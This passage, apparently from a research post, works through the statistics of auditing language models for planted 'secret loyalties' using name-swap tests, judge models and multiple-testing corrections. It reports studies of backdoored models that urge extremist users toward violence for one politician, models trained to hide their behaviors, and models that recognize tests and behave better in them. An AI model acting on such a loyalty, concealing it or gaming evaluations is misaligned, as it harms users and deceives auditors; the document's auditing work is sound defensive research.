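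The auditor can estimate the variance from a pilot study, as Messing recommends. Suppose that in a pilot with 31 repeats per template, the gaps of ordinary names vary between templates with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. Randomness in the responses alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8.8 points. Since variances add, real differences between templates account for a standard deviation of √(13.3² − 8.8²), or about ten points. Repeats are useful here because the auditor could not separate these two sources of variation with a single response per template.

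### Pairing names within a template

Real templates also differ in how often the model responds favorably, whatever the name. It might approve 70% of museum donations and 30% of building permits. If one candidate's queries were mostly about museums and another's mostly about permits, the first would look favored.

The remedy is to send the same templates with every name and take the difference between names within each template before averaging. A template that raises everyone's rate then has no effect on the gap. Miller recommends the same pairing when comparing two models on the same questions. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the difference. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 points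 to 8, and combining pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing does not remove the between-template variance in the formula above. That variance arises because the name matters more in some templates than in others, and only adding templates can reduce it.

If the auditor compares the candidate with just one other name, that name's rate is uncertain too, which doubles the variance. Detecting a ten-point gap then takes 310 queries for each name, even without differences between templates. Averaging over 100 comparison names instead adds only 1% to the variance. In a long audit, the other candidates can serve as the comparison names, so this requires no extra queries.

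Comparing the model with a trusted one takes more queries. Both models' gaps are uncertain, so detecting a ten-point difference between them takes 310 queries per candidate in each model. A cautious auditor might also want the null hypothesis to allow a five-point difference, which leaves only five points to detect. This raises the requirement to 1,237 queries per candidate in each model, or nearly 2,500 per candidate in total, 16 times the original 155.

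The two names should normally appear in separate prompts. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, instead gave small open models two first names and asked which fit better in a sentence such as "\_\_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". Across 30 sentences and 300,000 responses, the order of the names mattered more than their gender, age, popularity or race. The odds of a model choosing the name listed first ranged from about 2.5:1 to 22:1, depending on the model.

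Bhetwal and colleagues randomized the order of the names, which prevents a false preference for either name, but a strong order effect can still hide a real one. Suppose a model would choose one name 60% of the time if order had no effect. If the model also favors whichever name comes first by odds of 22 to 1, it will choose the preferred name about 97% of the time when it comes first and 6% when it comes second. The average is 51.7%, which is less than two points above 50% instead of ten.

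The auditor should also send the queries for different names in random order. *The Dice Roll Method* warns that a change in the model over time can look like random noise in a single set of results. If a company updates its model halfway through an audit that tests candidates alphabetically, the update could look like favoritism toward names in one half of the alphabet.

### Temperature zero

It may seem simpler to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the most probable one, and at zero it always picks the most probable. Repeats of a template should then give the same answer, with no within-template variance.

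But setting the temperature to zero changes what the auditor measures. Suppose the model says yes to an ordinary donor 70% of the time and to the principal 80% of the time. At temperature zero it says yes to both every time, and the ten-point gap disappears. In another template, where the rates are 45% and 55%, it always says no to the donor and yes to the principal, so the gap grows to 100 points. Miller shows that if the probability of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, temperature zero triples the variance between questions. Repeating each query would have reduced the sampling noise that temperature zero removes, but it can't reduce this added variance.

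Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same query differently. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks and everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across these combinations. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

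Customers of a commercial model can't usually control any of this. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the server may process a request alongside different requests each time, which can change the order of the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences even when requests ran one at a time, because the system sometimes reused stored calculations from earlier requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on the probabilities was negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model answers a yes-or-no question favorably about half the time, the probability of a favorable answer is in the middle of that range.

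Reading the probabilities directly is better than setting the temperature to zero. If the model answers in one word and the provider reveals the probability of "yes", a single query replaces all the repeats of that template. Apart from the small numerical differences, only the variance between templates remains. In the example, seven or eight templates with one query each would then be enough for 80% power. Elbouanani and colleagues used such probabilities to score their 2,412 names. The method fails if the provider hides the probabilities. It also does not suit models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the final word depends on the preceding reasoning.

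### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an audit with many tasks and few repeats. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave 50 programming tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It added phrases about whom the code was for to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It used 121 versions of the system prompt and sent each one with each task five times, for a total of 30,250 queries per model.

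When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs had serious security flaws. The figure was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the openly available model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have caused the refusals.

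Each version of the prompt received only 250 of the 30,250 responses, so the evidence for any one phrase is weaker than the total suggests. A rate of 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, against about 48 without a phrase. If the responses were independent, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, and a test at the 5% level would detect a true difference of that size about 70% of the time. The five repeats of each task are not fully independent, though pairing the results by task could recover some precision. With 120 phrases to compare against the baseline, one or two should differ by this much through luck. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but does not describe the test. Luck is a less convincing explanation because the significant phrases concern topics sensitive to the Chinese government.

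The result does not show a secret loyalty. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. The company suggests that training the model to follow the government's values may have taught it negative associations with the groups' names, which then affected the code it wrote.

### Errors by the judge

CrowdStrike could not check 30,250 programs by hand, so it used another language model as a judge to rate how vulnerable each one was. A human also rated 85 randomly chosen programs, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Any audit that scores free text this way has to allow for the judge's mistakes.

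Mistakes that don't depend on the name shrink a real gap. If the judge correctly labels a share *a* of the favorable responses and a share *b* of the unfavorable ones, then

measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true gap

If both shares are 91%, a ten-point gap looks like 8.2 points, and the auditor needs about 230 queries instead of 155. This makes the audit more expensive but does not lead to false accusations.

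A judge whose mistakes depend on the candidate's name can cause false flags. Suppose that the judge mislabels 9% of responses for most candidates, but labels 19% of one candidate's unfavorable responses as favorable. If the model doesn't favor this candidate and the true rate of favorable responses is 50%, the measured rate is 55%. With 619 queries, the test would wrongly flag the candidate 80% of the time, and with more queries it would do so almost always.

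A check like CrowdStrike's would not reveal this problem. Its 85 human ratings amount to fewer than one per version of the prompt, which is too few to tell whether the judge was harsher on code for Tibet than on code for a retailer. The tasks did not depend on the phrase, so the company could have hidden it from the judge. In other audits, removing the name from each response before judging helps, unless other details reveal the candidate. The auditor can also test the judge by changing only the name in stored responses and having the judge score them again, which requires no further queries to the suspect model.

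Adding judges reduces some of these errors. In Messing's study of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, overall differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. The 43.8% matters less in a name-swap test, because a judge that is lenient toward everyone raises all the rates together. Messing found that using three judges with three prompt wordings each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and repeats, at 120 times the original cost, gained only another 5%.

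Several judges can share the same bias. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from six families and found that some pairs failed the same questions more often than question difficulty could explain. Judges were also more likely to approve wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.5. If all the judges were trained on the same admiring articles about a candidate, their agreement is weak evidence that the response was favorable.

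Asking for a yes-or-no decision removes the need for a judge, but it misses favoritism that appears only in the text, such as a warmer tone or an omitted scandal.

### Comparing whole responses

The auditor can look for differences in the text without first deciding what counts as favorable. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, present a test for whether a change to a prompt changes the distribution of responses. In a name-swap audit the change would be the name, and the test would work as follows:

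1. Sample *k* responses to the prompt with one name and *k* with another.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a computer can calculate how similar two responses are.
3. Calculate the similarities among the first set of responses, and between the first set and the second.
4. Measure how much these two collections of similarities differ.
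5. Mix all 2*k* responses, divide them at random into two new sets, and repeat the calculation many times.

The p-value is approximately the share of random divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The test assumes that if the name has no effect, the responses are interchangeable, so every division is equally likely. Shuffling requires no new queries. With several templates, the auditor should shuffle responses only within each template, and a significant result then applies only to those templates.

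Rauba and colleagues demonstrated the method by asking models a medical question and telling them to play a role. GPT-4's answers changed significantly when it played a comedian but not when it played a doctor. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that smaller models respond less consistently to such instructions.

The test has two drawbacks for an audit of favoritism. First, it detects any difference in meaning, so responses about a steel company and a software company will differ even if the model treats both fairly. The names also affect the embeddings unless the auditor removes them. Second, its null hypothesis is exact equality, which two real names almost never satisfy. The test is more useful when the auditor compares how two models respond to the same name, or wants to know whether a candidate with an ordinary yes-or-no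 rate receives unusual treatment in longer answers. If the test finds a difference, someone has to read the responses to see whether it favors anyone.

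## Loyalties that show only under particular conditions

So far the example has assumed that the principal has the same ten-point average advantage on every topic. A loyalty can also be strong on a few topics and absent everywhere else, as in the hypothetical model loyal to Kim Jong Un. The number of queries an auditor needs then depends on how often the prompts trigger the loyalty, and comparing averages may no longer be the best test.

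### Two models with the same average

Suppose ordinary candidates get a yes 50% of the time in every template. Model A gives the principal a yes 60% of the time in every template. Model B gives the principal a yes every time in one template out of five, and 50% of the time in the other four. The principal's overall rate is 60% in both models.

The auditor sends 31 templates five times each. A test of the average flags the principal 80% of the time in model A and about 75% of the time in model B. A second test flags any candidate who gets five yes answers out of five on at least four templates. This test flags an ordinary candidate 1.5% of the time, the principal in model A 22% of the time, and the principal in model B 94% of the time. With real templates, the auditor would again have to compare names within each template.

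Averaging suits a small constant tilt, because every response adds a little evidence. It wastes most of its queries on model B, where four templates out of five contain no evidence at all. If the condition holds in a fraction *f* of the prompts, and the gap is δ when it holds, then

average gap = *f* × δ

If only a fraction *f* of topics meets the condition, the required number of queries grows by a factor of 1/*f*². With one topic in 50, a ten-point gap shrinks to an average of 0.2 points, and detecting it takes about 386,000 queries per candidate instead of 155.

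Testing each topic separately takes about a twentieth as many queries as testing the average. To keep the overall false positive rate for a candidate at 5%, the auditor can test each of the 50 topics at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That takes about 387 queries per topic, or roughly 19,300 per candidate. Testing 2,400 candidates would still take about 46 million queries.

### Waiting for one clear case

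Some behavior is so blatant that an ordinary model would never produce it, such as urging a user to commit sabotage on behalf of one politician. A single case is enough to justify an investigation, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate a rate. If each query has a probability *p* of producing the behavior, the probability of seeing nothing in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the behavior appears in 2% of queries, the auditor therefore needs about 150 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

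| Share of prompts that meet the condition | Queries to detect a 10-point gap by averaging | Queries to detect a 50-point gap by averaging | Queries to see blatant behavior once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15,457 | 619 | 30 |
| 2% | 386,000 | 15,457 | 150 |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 62,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 155 million | 6.2 million | 3,000 |

The averaging columns are for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. The last column is for a 95% chance of at least one sighting and assumes the model always acts when the condition holds. If the model acts only 70% of those times, *p* is 0.7 × *f*, and the 150 queries increase to 214.

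The rule also requires a different prompt for each query. If a condition holds in 2% of templates, the chance that none of five templates meets it is 90%, in which case repeating them won't help. With 155 templates used once each, the chance of missing the condition is about 4%.

The sighting rule fails if ordinary models occasionally behave the same way. A single yes to a museum donation is not evidence of favoritism, because the model says yes half the time for every candidate. Even a behavior that an innocent model shows once in 1,000 queries would appear about 360 times in an audit of 2,400 candidates with 150 queries each. The auditor then has to compare rates again, though this usually takes fewer queries than detecting a small tilt.

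### Five levels of knowledge

The audits by Lamerton and Roger show how well hidden a conditional loyalty can be. Their three models had 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the models often encouraged the user, even toward violence. In 200 test conversations that met these conditions, the models did this 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. They did it in at most one of 100 conversations about other politicians.

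The researchers then audited the models as if they knew progressively more about the loyalty. In the static audits, they wrote ten prompts in advance for each of five techniques. In the first, they asked the model directly whom it served. In two others, they supplied the opening words of its answer. In the fourth, they had it continue a text outside the usual chat format, and in the fifth, they let it write both sides of the conversation. They sampled each prompt three times, which gave 30 completions for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. The table combines the five techniques.

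| Level | What the auditor knows | Static detection rate: 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 ("ceiling") | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

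At level 4, direct questions worked best, with detection rates of 10%, 17% and 10%. Lamerton and Roger checked every response that a judge model flagged. Over the whole study they kept only 71 of the 106 flagged responses, so an audit that relied on the judge alone would have overstated its success by about half.

They also used Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic in which one language model holds long conversations with another. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level. The loyal behavior never appeared at the first three levels. At the ceiling level, where Petri played an angry supporter of the right politician, it appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of the audits for the three models.

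### What the zeros rule out

A detection rate of 0% in 30 completions does not mean that the true rate is zero. Reversing the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule gives the highest rate that would still produce no detections 5% of the time:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The one-sided upper bound is 9.5% for 30 completions and 13.9% for 20 Petri audits. Lamerton and Roger report about 11% and 16% because they use two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider.

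Both calculations treat the 30 completions as independent, but they came from only ten prompts. If the three repeats of a prompt always gave the same result, there would be only ten independent observations, and rates of up to 26% would remain plausible. The correct upper limit is probably between 9.5% and 26%. Combining the five techniques lowers it to between 2% and 6%, but this assumes that they all work equally well, which was clearly not true at level 4.

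These limits apply only to the kind of prompt used in the audit. A model that encourages extremists 70% of the time in conversations that trigger the behavior can have a true rate of zero when someone asks whom it serves. More completions of the same ten prompts would have lowered the limit but would not have helped the auditor find the loyalty.

### The right politician and four others

An auditor who sees loyal behavior cannot tell from that alone whom the model favors, or even whether anyone planted the loyalty. In the ceiling-level Petri audits, an untampered 1.5B model looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations, while the loyal model of the same size did so in eight. The difference could be due to chance (p is about 11%), but an auditor who saw only the untampered model's transcripts would have wrongly accused it. The prompts asked for help with extreme acts, and a weak model often helps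 whoever asks, which can look like loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger repeated the static ceiling audit of the 7B model with four other politicians' names. The true principal produced loyal behavior in 18% of 50 completions, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. This name-swap test points to the right person, but the evidence is weak, because nine cases against four for the closest rival gives a one-sided p-value of about 12%. An auditor would need about 137 independent completions per name to distinguish true rates of 18% and 8% with 80% power.

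In the Petri version of the comparison, with 20 audits per name, the true principal stood out on three of four scores at the ceiling level. At level 4, where the auditor knew the name but not the condition, it did not stand out. Changing the name helps detect a loyalty only if the prompts make the model act on it.

### Testing every pair

Lamerton and Roger argue that an auditor could identify the principal by testing every pair of candidate principal and activation condition, then comparing activation rates. They call this "computationally prohibitive" even for a moderately broad search. With 2,400 candidate principals, 50 conditions and 20 audits per pair, the search would take 2.4 million audits.

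At an assumed cost of one dollar per audit, the search would cost $2.4 million, which is too much for most academic groups but not for a large AI company or a government. If the loyalty appears in 40% of audits of the right pair, six audits per pair are enough to see it with 95% probability, which reduces the total to 720,000 audits. An auditor can reduce it further by skipping pairs that make little sense, such as a regional software company and nuclear sanctions, and by stopping early on unpromising ones.

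An auditor who already knows the condition has a far easier task, with six audits for each of 2,400 names, or 14,400 in total. The zeros at level 3 are less discouraging than they look, because the auditors there knew the condition but had only 20 conversations, which cannot cover thousands of possible names.

The claim that the full search would work is less convincing than the claim that it costs too much, because the search can only work if the right condition is on the auditor's list. An auditor can compile a fairly complete list of people and organizations with something to gain, but there is no comparable list of circumstances. The condition in this study, a user with extreme views who wanted to act on them for one politician's benefit, would not have appeared in a list of fifty policy topics.

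Audits can miss a loyalty even when they test the right pair of name and condition. Lamerton and Roger made three other versions of the 7B model, which acted on their loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations that met the condition. In 20 ceiling-level Petri audits of each version, one acted on its loyalty three times and the other two never did. The auditor knew both the name and the condition, but Petri's conversations apparently did not resemble the ones that set off the loyalty. A full search with 20 audits per pair would have missed two of these three models.

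Testing each of the search's 120,000 pairs at the 5% level would also produce about 6,000 false alarms. The auditor would need comparison names for every condition, because some conditions make a model more compliant no matter who benefits.

### Getting the model to suggest the condition

An auditor who cannot list the conditions may be able to get clues from the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, then trained it not to admit to the behavior. One behavior is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is favoritism toward a group of users, in which the model gives researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

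An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did well with behaviors that appear in nearly every response, such as flattery. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues write that the investigator "cannot identify something it never observes", and they name the loyalty to Russia among the behaviors that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out at all.

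The most successful tools used another language model to generate up to 100 varied prompts at a time. With the best one, the success rate rose to 58.0%. A related tool had the tested model write the user's messages. The model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the favoritism toward Anthropic in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It had rarely done so without the tool.

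Lamerton and Roger used the same idea as one of their five techniques and detected nothing at the first three levels. They tried only ten prompts, and the loyalty they tested was narrower. The tools also helped little with the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, which were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. Success on these models averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

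These success rates would be too generous for an audit that names a principal, because an investigator with ten guesses can be right once and wrong nine times, and each wrong guess could be a false accusation. The guesses work better as a list of conditions to try in name-swap tests with fresh queries.

### Models that recognize tests

In the instructions that Lamerton and Roger gave Petri at level 3, the activation condition also includes evidence that the situation is real and that the user is not a researcher probing the model. If a model recognizes every test and behaves well in all of them, *p* is zero and no number of queries will reveal the loyalty. Comparing averages also fails, because the expected gap in the audit is zero however large the gap is for real users.

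An audit can still work if the model recognizes only some of the auditor's prompts, but it needs more queries. If the model recognizes 90% of the prompts and hides its loyalty in those, the auditor needs ten times as many queries to see blatant behavior once, and 100 times as many to detect a gap by averaging. A search by averaging that needed 155 queries per candidate would then need about 15,500.

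Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. At each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

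A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily behave differently in one, as Li and colleagues stress, and the evidence on behavior is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. If a loyalty shrank in the same proportion, an auditor would need about five times as many queries to see it once and 24 times as many to detect it by averaging.

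Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found something different in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. This suggests that prompts that reveal an interest in favoritism are a bigger risk to a name-swap audit than prompts that merely look artificial. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites further results on both sides, including one in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers.

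The auditor can't rely on the model to mention its suspicions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model was often aware of being tested and did not always say so. For the later Mythos 5.2, the company looked for signs of awareness inside the model. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the results for the effect of awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

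Audits can still catch models that aren't trained to hide what they do. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedures on two harmless models and three that were trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging for catching careless attackers, but someone who plants a secret loyalty has good reason to train the model to conceal it.

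Name-swap tests have an advantage here because only the individual prompt has to look real. The model normally processes each query separately, so it cannot detect that 2,399 other names have appeared in the same template. The auditor can take templates from real users' requests and replace the names. A new name may still make the prompt look like a test, as when a museum asks about a donation from a dictator instead of a local company. If the model is stricter with such prompts, this alone could create a gap between the names.

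To find prompts that the suspect model could recognize as tests, the auditor can mix test prompts with real requests and ask a model which ones are tests, as Li and colleagues do. The suspect model might not answer honestly, so the auditor should also ask a trusted model of similar ability. An auditor with access to the suspect model's internals can also try changing the signals that distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represented the two differently inside the network. In a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, changing those signals made a model behave during a test as it did with real users. Customers who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot change its internal signals, so for them a clean audit rules out a loyalty only if the model did not recognize the test.

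## Limiting false accusations across thousands of names

Testing every candidate at the 5% level would produce a hundred-odd false accusations. To avoid them, the auditor has to make each test stricter. How much stricter depends on which kind of error the audit as a whole must avoid.

### Two error rates for a whole list

Suppose an audit flags *R* candidates, of whom *V* are innocent. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false accusation in the whole audit:

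family-wise error rate = P(*V* ≥ 1)

The "family" is the set of tests that this probability covers. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the average share of errors instead:

false discovery rate = expected value of *V*/*R*, counting *V*/*R* as zero when *R* = 0

If an audit flags 20 candidates and two of them are innocent, the share of errors is 10%. Under the family-wise standard, this audit fails as badly as one in which all 20 are innocent. The false discovery rate is the average share of errors over all the results the audit could have produced, so the share in any particular audit may be higher or lower.

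If the model favors no one, every flag is false. The share of flags that are false is then 100% when the audit flags anyone and zero otherwise, so its average (the false discovery rate) equals the probability of flagging anyone (the family-wise error rate). If the model does favor someone, the false discovery rate is no higher than the family-wise rate and can be much lower.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false accusations across all audits, with audits that flag no one counted as zero. A rate of 10% therefore does not mean that 90% of published accusations are correct. An auditor might prefer to limit the share of errors among only the audits that flag someone, but Benjamini and Hochberg rejected this measure because it is always 100% when no one is favored, whatever procedure is used.

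### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Three standard procedures turn a list of p-values into a list of flagged candidates. The table applies each one, with an error rate of 5%, to six invented candidates.

| Candidate | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
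| C | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Flagged | | A | A, B | A, B, C, D |

The Bonferroni procedure divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, here 0.05/6, and flags every candidate whose p-value is below that threshold. The probability of at least one false accusation can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each test, so it is at most 5%.

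The procedure in Holm's *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979) compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Here it stops at candidate C, whose p-value of 0.027 is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

Relaxing the cutoff this way still keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose four of the six candidates are innocent. There is at least a 95% chance that all four of their p-values are above 0.05/4. When the procedure reaches the first innocent candidate, it has flagged at most the two favored ones, so the cutoff is no higher than 0.05/4 and the procedure stops without flagging the innocent candidate. This holds however the tests are related. Holm concluded that his procedure should always replace Bonferroni's, since it controls the same error rate and never flags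 fewer candidates.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives the *i*-th a cutoff of *i* × 0.05/*m*. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its cutoff, and flags that candidate and every candidate with a smaller p-value. Candidate D passes because its p-value of 0.030 is below its cutoff of 0.0333. Candidate C is also flagged because its p-value is smaller than D's, even though it is slightly above its own cutoff. Testing six innocent candidates at a cutoff of 0.0333 would produce 0.2 false flags on average, which is 5% of the four flags observed.

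Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference with a clinical trial that compared two treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes. The Bonferroni procedure found three significant differences, one in allergic reactions and two in bleeding. Their own procedure found those three and a reduction in deaths, which had a p-value of 0.0095. The physicians had reported that reduction without correcting for multiple comparisons.

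### The price of a longer list

With 2,400 candidates, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/2,400, or about one in 48,000. A candidate's measured gap then has to be 4.10 standard errors above zero instead of 1.645. The formula for 80% power gives

*n* = 0.25 × (4.10 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 610

queries per candidate, compared with 155 for a single suspect. The auditor tests 2,400 times as many candidates but needs only about four times as many queries for each.

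| Candidates | Cutoff in standard errors | Queries per candidate | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 155 | 155 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 292 | 2,920 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 427 | 42,700 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 560 | 560,000 |
| 2,400 | 4.10 | 610 | 1.46 million |
| 10,000 | 4.42 | 691 | 6.9 million |
| 100,000 | 4.89 | 822 | 82 million |

Each tenfold increase in the length of the list adds about 130 queries per candidate, because the tail of the normal distribution is very thin. The probability that luck alone produces a difference of more than *z* standard errors falls roughly in proportion to *e* to the power −*z*²/2. To make that probability *m* times smaller, *z*² needs to rise by only about twice the natural logarithm of *m*, and the number of queries grows roughly in line with *z*².

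After 155 queries per candidate, the largest measured gap among the 2,399 innocent candidates will typically be about 14 points by chance, which is larger than the principal's true gap of ten. After 610 queries per candidate, the largest innocent gap falls to about seven points.

Stricter standards of proof require relatively few extra queries for the same reason. Reducing the probability of any false accusation from 5% to 1% raises the requirement from 610 to about 700 queries per candidate, and reducing the probability to 0.1% raises the requirement to about 830.

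The correction multiplies the number of queries an audit needs. The cautious design described earlier, which compares two models and allows a five-point difference between them, needs nearly 2,500 queries to test one candidate alone. To test 2,400 candidates, it needs nearly 9,800 queries for each, or 23 million in total.

### One principal or a favored bloc

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs fewer queries than Bonferroni at the same error rate only if the model favors many candidates. With a single principal, there are usually no other strong results to relax the cutoff, so the principal's p-value has to be below 0.1/2,400 when the false discovery rate is 10%. This takes about 570 queries per candidate, compared with 610 for Bonferroni at 5%. The difference comes from the higher error rate, since Bonferroni at 10% would also need about 570.

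A model might instead favor a whole bloc, such as the officials and companies of one country. Each of them then lowers the bar for the others:

| Favored candidates | Queries per candidate for 80% power | Favored candidates flagged, on average | Innocent candidates flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 445 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 350 | 40 | 4 |
| 200 | 270 | 160 | 16 |

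With 50 favored candidates and 350 queries per candidate, Bonferroni at 5% would find only about 18, while Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% finds 40. Holm's procedure would barely improve on Bonferroni, because even after flagging all 50 it would divide the 5% threshold by 2,350 instead of 2,400, which reduces the number of queries needed by about one per candidate.

Finding 40 instead of 18 means accepting a list that almost certainly includes someone innocent. The errors are concentrated among the weakest results. In this example, a candidate who just passes the cutoff is about as likely to be innocent as favored, even though the error rate for the whole list is 10%.

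### A public accusation or a list of leads

Benjamini and Hochberg argued that controlling the family-wise error rate matters when a single error would make the overall conclusion wrong. They recommended controlling the false discovery rate for screening, such as testing many chemicals as possible drugs, where some false leads are acceptable but too many would burden the next stage of research.

If the auditor plans to test the flagged candidates again, four wrongly flagged names among 44 lead only to some extra queries. But a published accusation that a company's model secretly serves a named politician could damage both the company and the politician, and someone wrongly accused would not be helped by the other names on the list being correct. Public accusations therefore call for controlling the family-wise error rate, preferably at a level stricter than 5%.

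How much stricter the error rate should be depends partly on how rare loyalties are. Suppose auditors examine 100 models, ten of which have a principal, with a family-wise error rate of 10% and 80% power. They will find about eight of the ten principals, but they will also accuse an innocent candidate in about nine of the 90 clean models. Roughly half of the audits that accuse anyone will therefore accuse only innocent candidates. A family-wise rate of 1% requires about 130 more queries per candidate, and it would reduce these false alarms to about one for every eight audits that find the principal.

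Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, separate flagging from certification. To flag groups that an algorithm treats differently, they test whether each group's gap exceeds a stated tolerance and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This method suits a list of leads and is easy to combine with a minimum gap. Their certification method is less convincing. They certify a model as fair if the test finds no significant difference, so an auditor who collects very little data could certify almost any model. An equivalence test avoids this problem.

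### Finding discriminating employers

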